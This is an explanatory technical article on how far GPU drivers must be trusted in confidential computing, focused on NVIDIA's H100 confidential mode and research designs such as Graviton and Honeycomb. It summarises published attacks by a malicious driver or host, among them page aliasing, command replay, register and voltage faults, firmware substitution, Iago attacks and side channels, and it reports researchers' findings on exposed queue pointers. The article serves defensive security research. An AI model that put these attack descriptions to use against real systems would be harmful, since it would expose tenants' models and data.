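# Trusted, partially trusted and untrusted GPU drivers in confidential computing

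## What a GPU driver does and what it means to trust it

Confidential computing is a way of running software on a machine whose owner the user does not trust. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network, but a processor ordinarily works on unencrypted data, which whoever controls the machine can read. Confidential computing protects data during processing with hardware that keeps out even the machine's administrator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) cites the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body at the Linux Foundation. The definition requires hardware that isolates the environment in which the computation runs and signed evidence of what that environment contains.

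The first confidential computing systems protected only the central processor (CPU), but much sensitive work, machine learning in particular, now runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators. Software on the CPU, called the driver, sets up the accelerator's memory and sends it commands. GPU drivers are large and have a poor security record. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) mentions one Linux driver of more than three million lines, and cites a Google figure for 2023 that four of nine previously unknown Android flaws that gave attackers higher privileges were in GPU drivers. Anyone who designs a confidential system with a GPU must therefore decide whether users have to trust the driver, which depends on what the driver can access.

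### One job, from the application to the GPU and back

Suppose a company rents a server with a GPU, loads a language model and sends it a user's prompt. The model's weights must get into the GPU's memory, the GPU must run the right programs on them, and the answer must come back. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how this happens on an NVIDIA GPU, and *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement on an AMD GPU.

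The driver has two parts, a runtime and a kernel driver. The runtime is a library inside the application (NVIDIA's is CUDA) that turns calls to copy data or run code into GPU commands. The kernel driver is part of the operating system. It configures the hardware, responds to interrupts from the GPU and manages the GPU's memory.

At the start, the kernel driver creates a channel for the application, which is a command queue and the only way to submit work to the GPU. The kernel driver also builds a set of page tables, which translate the addresses that a program uses into physical locations in memory. A server GPU has its own device memory, separate from the computer's main memory, and its own page tables. When the application requests space for the weights, the kernel driver chooses the device memory and enters it in these tables. This step matters greatly for security because the page tables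 determine which program can reach which data. If the driver enters one physical page in two applications' tables (page aliasing), each application can access the other's data.

Next the weights have to cross the PCIe bus, the link between CPU and GPU. The runtime places them in a buffer in main memory and submits a copy command with a source and a destination address. A copy engine on the GPU then moves the data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory itself while the CPU does other things. The prompt and the code of each GPU kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, are copied the same way.

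Submitting a command takes several steps:

1. The runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer in main memory.
2. It records the size and position of the group in a ring buffer, a queue that wraps round to its beginning when it reaches its end.
3. It writes a pointer to the new entry into one of the GPU's control registers. These registers appear at addresses in the CPU's own memory map, so that an ordinary memory write sets them. The name for this is memory-mapped input/output (MMIO).
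4. The GPU's command processor fetches the group, updates a second register to show that it has done so, and forwards the commands to whichever engine should carry them out.

The command group that launches a GPU kernel contains the code's address and entry point, the number of threads, and the parameters, including the addresses of the weights and the prompt. Anyone who can change these values can make the GPU run different code or read different data. Once the GPU has computed the answer, it notifies the CPU through an interrupt or a value in a shared buffer. The copy engine copies the generated text back to main memory, and the runtime returns it to the application.

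The driver works with device firmware, the software that runs on small processors inside the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined NVIDIA's H100, where one such processor handles initialisation and resource management and exchanges messages with the kernel driver. The firmware is bundled with the driver. At start-up, the kernel driver unpacks the firmware images into main memory, and a separate security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before any of them runs. The driver can therefore withhold the firmware but cannot replace it without detection. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MOLE*, found no such verification of the firmware on an Arm Mali GPU.

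Phones and many laptops use integrated GPUs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) distinguishes these, which share main memory with the CPU, from discrete GPUs, which have dedicated memory. With the wrong page tables, an integrated GPU can also access the memory of ordinary programs. A conventional driver fully controls either kind of GPU because it writes the page tables and registers and sets up the buffers that commands pass through.

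### What protects the CPU, and why that protection stops at the GPU

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as "a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system". Software outside the TEE, even the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines on a host), cannot read what is inside and cannot alter it without detection. A TEE is not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine, so a user also has to consider where the machine is and who has access to it.

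A TEE can protect either a single process or a whole virtual machine. To use the first kind, such as an Intel SGX enclave, the programmer has to divide the application into a trusted and an untrusted part. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA provide the second kind, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). According to *PAL*M* (2026), the advantage of CVMs is that they can run a full operating system, including its device drivers, without rewriting. This is the main reason a designer might put a GPU driver inside the protected environment.

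Attestation lets a remote user verify that the environment is real. The hardware computes a cryptographic digest of the firmware and software it has loaded, and signs the digest with a key that only genuine hardware holds. The user checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected value before sending any passwords, decryption keys or data. A valid attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is free of bugs.

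The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the promised protection. "Trusted" here means that the user relies on a component, whether or not that component is trustworthy. Designers try to keep the TCB small, reasoning that less code holds fewer flaws. Wang and Oswald accept size as a common measure but warn against ranking two designs by size alone. The warning is fair, because a small component with the highest privilege can do more damage than a large one with little privilege.

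CPU protection covers only the processor and the CVM's private memory. The hardware stops devices from reading that memory by DMA, so to send data to a device, software in the CVM has to encrypt it and place the result in a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), a region of ordinary shared memory that the device can read. Gu and colleagues explain that this is enough for disks and network cards, which only store or forward data, but not for a GPU, which has to compute on it. The code, weights and prompt must therefore be in GPU memory as plaintext at some point.

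Model parameters and intermediate results remain in device memory for the lifetime of the process, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential containers. If the GPU has no confidential mode, device memory is the one place where plaintext lacks hardware protection, and a conventional driver can read it. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* describes the same problem in Arm's architecture, which classes accelerators as untrusted peripherals. An attacker who has compromised the GPU's driver can steal data from a protected virtual machine that sends work to the GPU.

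*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the data at risk when a language model runs on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs: the weights, the prompts, the generated text and the KV cache (stored intermediate results for the text so far). A complete solution has to protect all of this data on the CPU, on the PCIe bus, in device memory and on the links between GPUs. The user also has to check two attestation reports, one about the virtual machine and one about the GPU.

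Even then, the hardware does not determine whether the driver must be trusted. Encrypting bus traffic requires keys, which some software on the CPU side must hold. In NVIDIA's design, the kernel driver negotiates a master secret with the GPU, and both sides derive every other key from it. An attacker who controls that driver can read whatever the keys protect.

### Three levels of trust

Published work has no common set of names for the positions that a designer can take, so the following are working definitions.

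A trusted driver is entirely inside the TCB, so the user relies on all of it for confidentiality and integrity, and an attacker who takes it over can read or alter the workload. With a partially trusted driver, the user relies on only a separated part of the driver, or on the driver for only some functions, to keep data secret or intact. An untrusted driver is one that the designer assumes an attacker already controls. It still operates the GPU, but other components have to guarantee confidentiality and integrity. These may be GPU hardware and firmware, a security monitor (small, more privileged software that intercepts the driver's actions) or a shim (a thin trusted layer that protects the data and checks critical operations).

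| What the user relies on for | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted driver | The whole driver | The whole driver | The driver and the host |
| Partially trusted driver | The separated part, or the driver in named functions only | The separated part, or the driver in named functions only | The whole driver and the host |
| Untrusted driver | Other components | Other components | The whole driver and the host |

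The last column hardly changes, so availability doesn't distinguish the levels. A driver can stop the job under any of the three by refusing to submit commands. The host can stop it too. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of a malicious hypervisor that removes a tenant's network access or disconnects power to the GPU, and they place such attacks out of scope. *SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEE designs that Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, found that most treat denial of service as a separate problem. It names AvaGPU, a design for GPUs in machines with Arm processors, as one of the few that analyse it. AvaGPU uses a scheduler that covers CPU and GPU jointly.

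A driver controlled by an attacker can still run a confidential job. Wang and colleagues explain that accelerator software can manage a workload, for instance by allocating memory for it, without access to its contents. The sensitive data can pass through the driver as ciphertext, while the driver sees register values, page tables and other metadata. This metadata still reveals some information, such as how much memory a job takes and when it starts.

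Page tables need more care than this account suggests. The same survey elsewhere lists them among the things an accelerator TEE must secure. The two statements are compatible if the driver may see page tables and propose changes, and a trusted component checks each change before it takes effect. Encryption on the bus cannot replace that check, because a wrong mapping exposes data after the GPU has decrypted it.

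The three levels refer to the kernel driver. Whether the runtime is trusted has to be stated separately, because it contains a good deal of code and designs that distrust the kernel driver treat it differently. Volos and colleagues place the application and the runtime together in a CPU TEE and trust both, but treat the kernel driver as hostile. Mai and colleagues trust neither the kernel driver nor the runtime.

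### Two meanings of "partially trusted"

In one sense, the phrase describes a driver whose code is split in two, with only one part trusted. *Glider* (2014) is an early example. Whereas a conventional driver is entirely inside the TCB, Glider keeps only resource isolation in a trusted "device kernel" inside the operating system and moves resource management into an untrusted library that each application loads. Metzger and colleagues similarly move the driver out of the operating system's kernel and transfer control of the GPU's page tables from the driver to a separate component that the operating system's vendor has vetted. Both designs trust the operating system, so neither is confidential computing, but the method also applies there.

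In the other sense, the phrase means that the user relies on a single, undivided driver for some purposes and not for others. NVIDIA's attestation procedure contains a small example, although NVIDIA's design as a whole treats the driver as trusted. The user relies on the driver to protect the session keys but not to establish that the GPU is genuine. To verify the GPU, a program in the CVM needs a chain of five certificates. It gets two from the GPU and three from the kernel driver, including the root certificate on which the rest depend. Gu and colleagues report that the verifier discards this root and uses a local copy instead, so that a compromised driver cannot undermine the chain.

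If a design splits the driver's code into trusted and untrusted pieces, an evaluator has to check whether the untrusted piece can bypass the trusted one, for example through a register that both can write. If the user instead trusts the whole driver for some functions but not others, there is no boundary inside the driver, so a flaw anywhere in its code can affect the functions the user relies on.

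A partially trusted driver can be hard to distinguish from an untrusted driver with a shim. A workable rule is to call the driver partially trusted if the trusted component does part of the driver's own job, such as writing page tables, and untrusted if that component only encrypts, intercepts and checks while the driver does the whole job. Some systems will fit either description.

### Where a driver runs and whether users trust it

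A driver inside a TEE is usually trusted, but it does not have to be. The design of Honeycomb, a system by Mai and colleagues, places both the kernel driver and the runtime inside TEEs but keeps them outside the TCB. The kernel driver runs in a sandbox, a virtual machine separate from the application's, with its own TEE (the prototype had not yet enabled AMD's protection for it). The runtime sits in the application's CVM, next to the user's data. One security monitor beneath the driver inspects its traffic to the GPU, including changes to page tables, and another in the application's CVM controls which GPU kernels the application can launch. These monitors are needed to protect the user from the driver because the driver's TEE only protects it from the host.

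On a computer without a TEE, the GPU driver runs in the operating system's kernel and every user trusts it completely. Metzger and colleagues move the driver to a less privileged place, which limits the damage it can do to the rest of the system. Whether the user's GPU data are safe from the driver depends on what it can still access.

### How the levels correspond to published labels

Wang and colleagues sort designs by what the CPU's TEE encloses. In a "TEE without accelerator driver", the TEE protects only the workload, while in a "TEE with accelerator driver" it also protects the driver and libraries such as CUDA. Of the 51 designs, 19 are of the first type and 23 of the second, and the remaining nine do not depend on a CPU TEE for this purpose. In their view, the TEE must include the driver only in specific cases, such as on platforms whose firmware and hardware the designer cannot modify.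 "With" mostly corresponds to a trusted driver and "without" to an untrusted one, but the labels describe where the driver runs, which does not always match whether it is trusted, as Honeycomb shows.

Lu and colleagues divide GPU TEEs differently, into "VM-style" and "shim-style" designs. A VM-style design puts everything into one virtual machine, which makes the TCB large. Their examples are NVIDIA's H100 and ACAI, a design for Arm CCA. A shim-style design protects only the essential components to keep the TCB small, as in StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE, all for Arm processors. The VM-style category closely matches the trusted-driver category. The shim-style category is narrower than the untrusted-driver category because it leaves out designs such as Graviton, in which the GPU's own command processor enforces isolation.

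Neither scheme has a label for the partially trusted driver. Wang and colleagues come closest when they say that some designs, including Honeycomb, split the accelerator's software stack for security because most drivers and libraries are large and contain bugs.

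## What a malicious driver could do under each assumption

A driver can become malicious if an attacker exploits a flaw in it or if the machine's operator installs an altered copy. Either way, the attacker gains the driver's normal privileges. Most of the attacks below are normal driver operations performed with a wrong address or in the wrong order.

Volos and colleagues designed Graviton to protect against an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor and has physical access to the server. They trust the application, the runtime, and the CPU and GPU packages with their firmware. Wang and colleagues list a broader set of 16 attack vectors against accelerators, five of which need physical access. Some target the job's code, data and page tables. Others target the accelerator's software, registers and hardware, or the job's authenticity, for instance by sending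 the job to an emulated device that the attacker can watch.

The survey lists placing the driver inside a TEE as a defence against attacks on accelerator software, but this stops only attackers outside the TEE. A designer who trusts the driver is largely assuming that no attacker already controls it.

### Memory before and after a job

Page aliasing is one way a driver can misuse its control of the page tables. The driver can also map the victim's data to an unprotected region, where software on the CPU can read it without the help of a second program. Wang and Oswald describe this risk for StrongBox, where the CPU and GPU share memory. Finally, the driver can build a new program's page tables in memory that already contains entries chosen by the attacker. Graviton therefore clears that memory before using it.

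When a job ends, the driver gives its memory to the next program, which can read any data left in it unless something clears it first. Drivers have failed to prevent this even when no attacker controlled them. In 2014 Lee and colleagues found that NVIDIA and AMD GPUs did not initialise newly allocated memory pages. With only ordinary user permissions, they used leftover browser images to identify the web pages a user had visited with 95.4% accuracy. In the same year Maurice and colleagues recovered data from GPU memory after a soft reboot. Wang and Oswald, who review both attacks, say that vendors have since patched many of these flaws but that GPU TEE designs often overlook clearing memory. A malicious driver can reintroduce the flaw by not clearing memory between programs.

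Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver on NVIDIA's H100 signs its clearing commands and sends them to a security processor on the GPU. The signature prevents the host from altering the commands, but a malicious driver can withhold them. A reset gives stronger protection because the security processor then deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the system bus.

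### Commands and transfer buffers

Correct page tables do not stop a driver from changing commands. A command in the victim's channel runs in the victim's address space, so one that copies the model's weights into an unprotected buffer looks like any other copy.

The attacker can also leave every command intact and interfere with the sequence. Wang and colleagues list shuffling, replaying, dropping and prematurely ending tasks. Suppose a training job adds up corrections from many batches of data. If the driver submits one addition twice, that batch counts double and the result is wrong. Encryption alone does not prevent this because a copied ciphertext is still valid. Graviton combines authenticated encryption with a counter for each channel, so a repeated, missing or misplaced command fails the GPU's check.

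Wang and colleagues object that this kind of protection covers single commands but not the order of a whole AI task, whose layers depend on one another. The counter seems to resolve this objection for commands within one channel, but it does not enforce the order between channels. It also does not prove to parties who distrust each other, such as the model's owner and the data's owner, that the job followed the agreed steps.

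Trusting the driver does not fully prevent this attack either, because the host can interfere with the driver's messages. Gu and colleagues intercepted the messages between the H100's kernel driver and the GPU's firmware. The contents were encrypted, but the pointers to the next message to read or write were in plaintext in shared memory. An attacker on the host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip messages, which the researchers say may partly undermine the integrity of execution.

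The driver also sets up the buffers through which data passes between main memory and the GPU. If the data is in plaintext there, the driver can read and alter it. If the data is encrypted, what the driver can do depends on who has the keys. On the H100, the kernel driver has them, so encryption protects the data from the host but not from the driver. In Graviton, the GPU's command processor sends its key to the runtime in encrypted form through the driver, which cannot decrypt it.

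### Registers and firmware

A malicious driver can use control registers to bypass protections elsewhere. It can substitute different page tables by changing the register that holds the address of those in use. Through other registers, it can start or stop a job early or trigger an unauthorised transfer. It may also be able to read device memory directly through addresses in the CPU's memory map. In confidential mode, the H100 has a firewall that blocks the host from most registers and from protected device memory.

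Wrong voltage or frequency settings can make a GPU compute incorrectly. The registers that control these settings are easier to overlook because they give no access to data. Wang and Oswald describe an attack by Sabbagh and colleagues (2020) that used such faults to recover an encryption key from an AMD GPU in 15 minutes. Sun and colleagues changed the voltage of NVIDIA GPUs through the driver and reduced the accuracy of image-recognition networks by 69.1% on average. Many GPU TEE prototypes, including Graviton, leave the part of the driver that controls these settings outside the TCB. Wang and Oswald present such an attack on GPU TEEs as possible but not demonstrated.

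A driver that loads device firmware can try to load a malicious version. The H100's signature check prevents this, but many accelerators have no such check, and the firmware attack MOLE exploited this on an Arm GPU. Wang and colleagues surveyed designs that used 44 accelerator devices, 34 of which had no attestation. If a GPU has no secret hardware key to prove its identity, a driver can also present a software imitation of the GPU and collect everything the user sends to it.

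### False reports to trusted code

Trusted code that uses an untrusted driver has to act on the values the driver returns, and a false value can do damage even if the driver has no access to protected memory. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious operating system could make a protected program undermine its own security by returning a carefully chosen sequence of integers. For example, if the program requests new memory and the operating system returns an address inside the program's working data, the program will overwrite its own data when it writes to that address.

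Wang and colleagues include Iago attacks in their catalogue. A driver might report the wrong address for a victim's page table, so that the TEE protects an irrelevant region and leaves the real table exposed. It might also replay an old register value to make the computation go wrong.

An attacker can also target a trusted driver. The H100's security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it uses an unprotected value in shared memory to report that it has finished clearing memory. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker on the host could manipulate this value. The driver might then treat memory as clear when it is not, although they do not show that this leaks data.

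Trusted code can detect a false report only if it has something independent to compare it with. Hypervisor-level software can check values that pass between the host and the TEE, and Wang and colleagues consider this a partial defence. In Graviton, the GPU adds an authentication code to its report of each new memory mapping for a protected program, so the driver can withhold the report but cannot forge it.

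### The attacks at each level of trust

In the table, the attacker controls all of a trusted or untrusted driver, or the untrusted part of a partially trusted one. Designs within a trust level differ, so each column uses one reference case. The trusted driver is NVIDIA's, in a CVM with an H100. The partially trusted driver is a minimal split, in which the trusted part controls only the page tables and the registers that point to them. The untrusted driver is Graviton's.

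| Driver's power and the attack | Trusted driver | Partially trusted driver | Untrusted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing page tables: page aliasing | Excluded by assumption | Blocked: the trusted part checks each mapping | Blocked: the GPU checks each mapping |
| Submitting commands: changes, replay, reordering | Excluded by assumption | Left open | Blocked within a channel by authenticated encryption and a counter |
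| Copying data: reading transfer buffers | Excluded by assumption: the driver has the keys | Left open | Blocked by encryption with keys the driver lacks |
| Setting registers: switching page tables, causing faults | Excluded by assumption | Switching blocked; faults left open | Switching blocked; faults left open |
| Clearing memory: leftover data | Excluded by assumption during a session; blocked at a reset | Left open | Blocked: the GPU clears pages before another program gets them |
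| Loading firmware: malicious code on the GPU | Blocked by a signature check | Left open unless the GPU checks signatures | Excluded by assumption: the design trusts the firmware |
| Reporting results: Iago attacks | Excluded by assumption | Left open, except for reports from the trusted part | Blocked for memory mappings; other values need their own checks |

The middle column would show stronger protection for a design that moves more of the driver into the trusted part. HIX, for example, puts the main functions for controlling the GPU in an SGX enclave. According to Wang and Oswald, it also prevents the operating system from learning the commands and data sent to the GPU. In the minimal split, controlling the page tables is not enough to keep data confidential, because the untrusted part can still submit a command that copies the data out.

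### One page out of 256

Suppose a victim's model weights occupy 1 MB of device memory, in 4 KB physical pages numbered 1,024 to 1,279. The driver adds an entry for page 1,100 to another program's page table. If nothing stops it, that program can read 4,096 bytes of plaintext, or 2,048 weights at 16 bits each. If the entry also permits writing, the program can change them. The driver can do the same for the other 255 pages. On a GPU that also supports 128 KB pages, such as those Volos and colleagues describe, eight entries would expose the whole megabyte.

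The attack succeeds if the driver is trusted. On the H100, the driver sends page table changes as encrypted commands, and the GPU carries them out because the CVM has full privileges to configure it. The other program would have to be in the same CVM, since that CVM has exclusive use of the GPU. An attacker on the host cannot make the same change without the keys.

If the driver is split, the untrusted part has to ask the trusted part to add the entry. If the trusted part has a record of which program owns page 1,100, it can reject the request, and the other program gets no access to the page. The trusted part must also control the register that points to the page tables. Otherwise, the untrusted part can build its own tables that include page 1,100 and point the GPU to them. A split that leaves page tables in the untrusted part exposes the page just as a conventional driver would.

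With an untrusted driver, the outcome depends on a check outside the driver. Graviton's command processor records the owner of each page and rejects the entry, so the weights stay private and unchanged. Encrypting only the bus traffic would not protect the page. Even with Graviton's check, the driver can refuse to map page 1,100 for the victim, whose job then has 255 usable pages and probably fails.

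### Attackers that the driver's trust level does not settle

Zhu and colleagues (2021) attached a snooping device to an unencrypted PCIe bus and reconstructed neural networks with the same parameters as the originals. Encryption prevents this attack whether or not the driver is trusted, but some information remains visible. Hu and colleagues (2020) assumed that an attacker could see only memory addresses and traffic volume, and still inferred a neural network's structure with 75.9% accuracy. Wang and Oswald describe both attacks.

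Protection beyond the PCIe bus depends on the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its device memory nor NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, and that the newer B100 encrypts both. Wang and Oswald list the H100 among GPUs with memory encryption but say the details are unclear. This disagreement has limited importance because the memory is inside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. NVLink is outside the package, so its encryption matters more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* confirms that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts the link.

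Another tenant's malicious GPU kernel can read a victim's memory if the page tables are wrong. The driver's trust level affects that risk, but the kernel can also observe the victim through shared hardware when the page tables are correct. Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) used memory allocation, performance counters and timing to infer the number of neurons in another program's neural network.

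Dividing a GPU between tenants does not necessarily remove these channels. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each tenant separate computing units and memory, but Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that all the instances shared one cache of address translations. Two cooperating programs in different instances could use it to pass data at about 31 KB per second. Giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine avoids the problem, but then other virtual machines cannot share it. The H100 also disables its performance counters in confidential mode.

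**Timing observation.** An untrusted driver can see when each command goes to the GPU and when it finishes. Telekine showed that an attacker could use the running times of GPU kernels to classify the images being processed. Moving the driver into a CVM hides only some of these events from the host. Gu and colleagues examined 4,394 transfers between the H100's driver and firmware and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. They recommend constant-time handling or added noise. Graviton's threat model excludes side channels.

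**Denial of service.** Even a careful design may have to let an untrusted driver stop a job. Graviton's GPU normally requires the application's authorisation before it releases a protected channel. A crashed application cannot give it, so the GPU also accepts the driver's request without authorisation. A malicious driver can use this exception to end a running job, but it gains no data because the GPU clears the pages first. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting schedulers from CPU TEEs such as Hora, whose formally verified scheduler gives an application regular time to run. Such a scheduler could stop other software from crowding out a job, but it could not stop an operator from switching off the machine.

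## Trusting the whole driver inside a confidential virtual machine

The simplest way to protect a GPU driver from the host is to move all of it into the user's CVM and trust it there. NVIDIA took this approach with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and was the first commercial GPU line with a confidential mode. Existing applications run on it without changes, although NVIDIA had to modify the runtime, the kernel driver and the GPU itself.

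NVIDIA has published few details of the mechanism. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it from patents, talks, source code and experiments. They presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the machine learning systems conference MLSys in 2026.

### From an idle GPU to a confidential job

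In the earlier example of a company that rents a server to run its language model, the server's operator first switches the GPU to confidential mode. The GPU can store this setting in a memory chip on the board and applies it at the next reset. The operator must not install a real GPU driver on the host, because it would take control of the GPU and make it unavailable to the guest (the software inside the virtual machine). According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the host normally uses a stub driver, a placeholder that hides the GPU from the host's operating system.

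The hypervisor now assigns the entire GPU to the company's CVM, which is called pass-through, so only the driver there can use the GPU. So far, the company has had to trust the operator that confidential mode is on, since anyone who controls the host can also turn it off. The remaining steps give the company its own evidence that the mode is on.

**Signed firmware.** Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of its security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and verifies the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles tasks specific to confidential computing, such as clearing memory. To start the GSP, the guest's kernel driver sends the FSP the location of an initial piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks these and launches the code, which then fetches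 and authenticates the much larger resource manager. The GSP also verifies and starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe the details because this happens inside the GPU.

Confidential mode reserves most of the GPU's memory, 90% for example, as a protected region. A firewall blocks the host from accessing this region and most control registers. Once the GPU's compute units have accessed the protected region, they cannot access memory outside it. The copy engines move data across the boundary and encrypt whatever leaves. The GSP and SEC2 also handle some transfers.

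The kernel driver and the GSP use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys, to set up an encrypted session. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with a private value it keeps. Both sides get the same master secret, which someone recording the traffic cannot compute.

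**The session keys.** From this master secret, the two sides derive 44 keys on an H100:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults.
- Six protect traffic to SEC2. Some encrypt data and others sign commands.
- Thirty-two protect the copy engines. The GPU has eight logical copy engines, and each has four keys, one for each direction of transfer in the kernel driver and one for each direction in the runtime.

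**Attestation.** A valid firmware signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but an operator could still install an old version with a known flaw. A verification program in the CVM therefore requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the firmware and driver versions. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed files of expected values for those versions, compares them with the report, and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If these checks pass, the user can set the GPU to a "ready" state, which allows CUDA programs to run.

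The GPU's report covers only part of the system. The driver runs in the CVM, so only the CVM's own attestation can show that it is the expected driver, and only if the CVM's measurements include the driver files. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together. In a reference design for confidential containers, NVIDIA adds a key broker, a service that releases the model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The company that owns the model can then store it encrypted on the operator's disks.

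The runtime gets its copy-engine keys from the kernel driver. It encrypts the weights in the CVM's private memory and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer in shared memory. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes the weights into the protected region. The generated text returns by the same route in reverse.

The encryption algorithm, AES-GCM, combines each key with a 96-bit number that changes with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this prevents replay because the receiver keeps its own count and ignores any number supplied with the message. If an attacker records message 7 and resends it when the GPU expects message 8, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the wrong number and the integrity check fails. The same key and number must never encrypt two different messages, so NVIDIA's software replaces a key before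 its numbers run out.

### Why the user has to trust this driver

The kernel driver takes part in the key agreement, so an attacker who controls it can derive all 44 keys and decrypt everything in the staging buffers. This includes the runtime's data, because the kernel driver hands out the runtime's keys.

Even if the runtime negotiated its own keys with the GPU and kept them from the driver, the guest would still have full rights to configure the GPU. A malicious driver could therefore use page aliasing to read the weights after the GPU decrypted them.

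Users also rely on the driver's programmers to make no mistakes. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the programmers have to decide which objects go into shared memory and how to protect each one. Gu and colleagues note that this makes the software more complicated and increases the risk of leaving some data unprotected. Such an error could expose data to the host even if no attacker had compromised the driver.

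### Which attackers the design stops

NVIDIA designed the system to defend against an attacker who controls the host. Such an attacker may run a malicious hypervisor, inspect shared memory, record traffic on the PCIe bus, try to install altered firmware, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. The system addresses these attacks with encryption, signature checks, the firewall and the clearing of memory at reset.

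Servers also have a management processor that lets technicians control the machine remotely, even when the main operating system is not running. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the management paths that could reach a tenant's data and restrict the rest to anonymous information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. Those counters can reveal a program's behaviour, so this mode is unsuitable for secret data.

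The design does not protect the user from a compromised guest. If a flaw in the company's web-facing model server gives an attacker administrator rights inside the CVM, the attacker can read the session keys from the driver's memory or instruct the driver to copy the weights out of the GPU. The CPU's memory encryption does not help because the attacker is already inside the CVM, and the GPU receives only valid requests.

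Attestation may not reveal the intrusion either. The company would already have accepted a correct report before the attack began, since attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA. The guest's operating system can check a driver's signature when it loads the driver, which prevents an attacker from substituting an unsigned copy. But the check does not remove exploitable bugs from the genuine driver, and an attacker who can forge attestation may avoid the checks altogether.

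### What researchers found on the H100

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the GPU's firmware or the main parts of the runtime. Gu and colleagues therefore began with the open code, adding monitoring code to the kernel driver and its companion UVM driver, which automatically moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. To observe the closed runtime, they replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a modified version that recorded each use of a key. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and presentations.

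The patents assign the attestation report and the switch to confidential mode to SEC2, while an NVIDIA presentation assigns both to the FSP. The researchers see no security consequence in the discrepancy because the user has to trust both processors either way.

To test the firewall, they wrote a program that read the H100's entire 16 MB register range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it on one GPU in ordinary mode and another in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, and 99.78% returned zero.

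In their MLSys presentation, Gu and colleagues say the firewall hides 99.78% of control registers. That figure probably overstates the effect, because 80.25% of the reads already returned errors in ordinary mode, and many of those addresses may not be usable registers. The drop from 333,000 readable fields to 1,042 is a better measure. NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining fields do, and the test did not cover writes.

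The researchers then examined six paths by which data cross between the CVM and the GPU.

| Data path | Protection | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the kernel driver and the GSP | Encrypted contents | Address table, queue pointers and message headers |
| Memory transfers between the kernel driver and the GSP | Encrypted data | Differences in timing that depend on transfer size |
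| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted reports | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Page movements and page table changes by the UVM driver | Encrypted commands, after a signed set-up stage | Queue, pointers and completion signals of the set-up stage |
| Commands to clear memory | Signed but unencrypted | The commands and their completion signals |
| Data, code and launches from CUDA programs | Encryption keys observed; treatment of launch details inferred | Not established |

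**Commands to the GSP.** The exposed address table gives the location of every element in the two message queues. An attacker on the host would first have to find this table in the server's memory, which turned out to be easy. The table starts at the beginning of a memory page and its first entry is its own address, so a program can check whether each page starts with that page's address. The researchers confirmed from the hypervisor that they could follow the table to the queues and read the message headers. One header field gives the number of elements in a message, and a value greater than one often identifies the type of command. The host can also alter the queue pointers, with the effects on message order described earlier. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this information as well.

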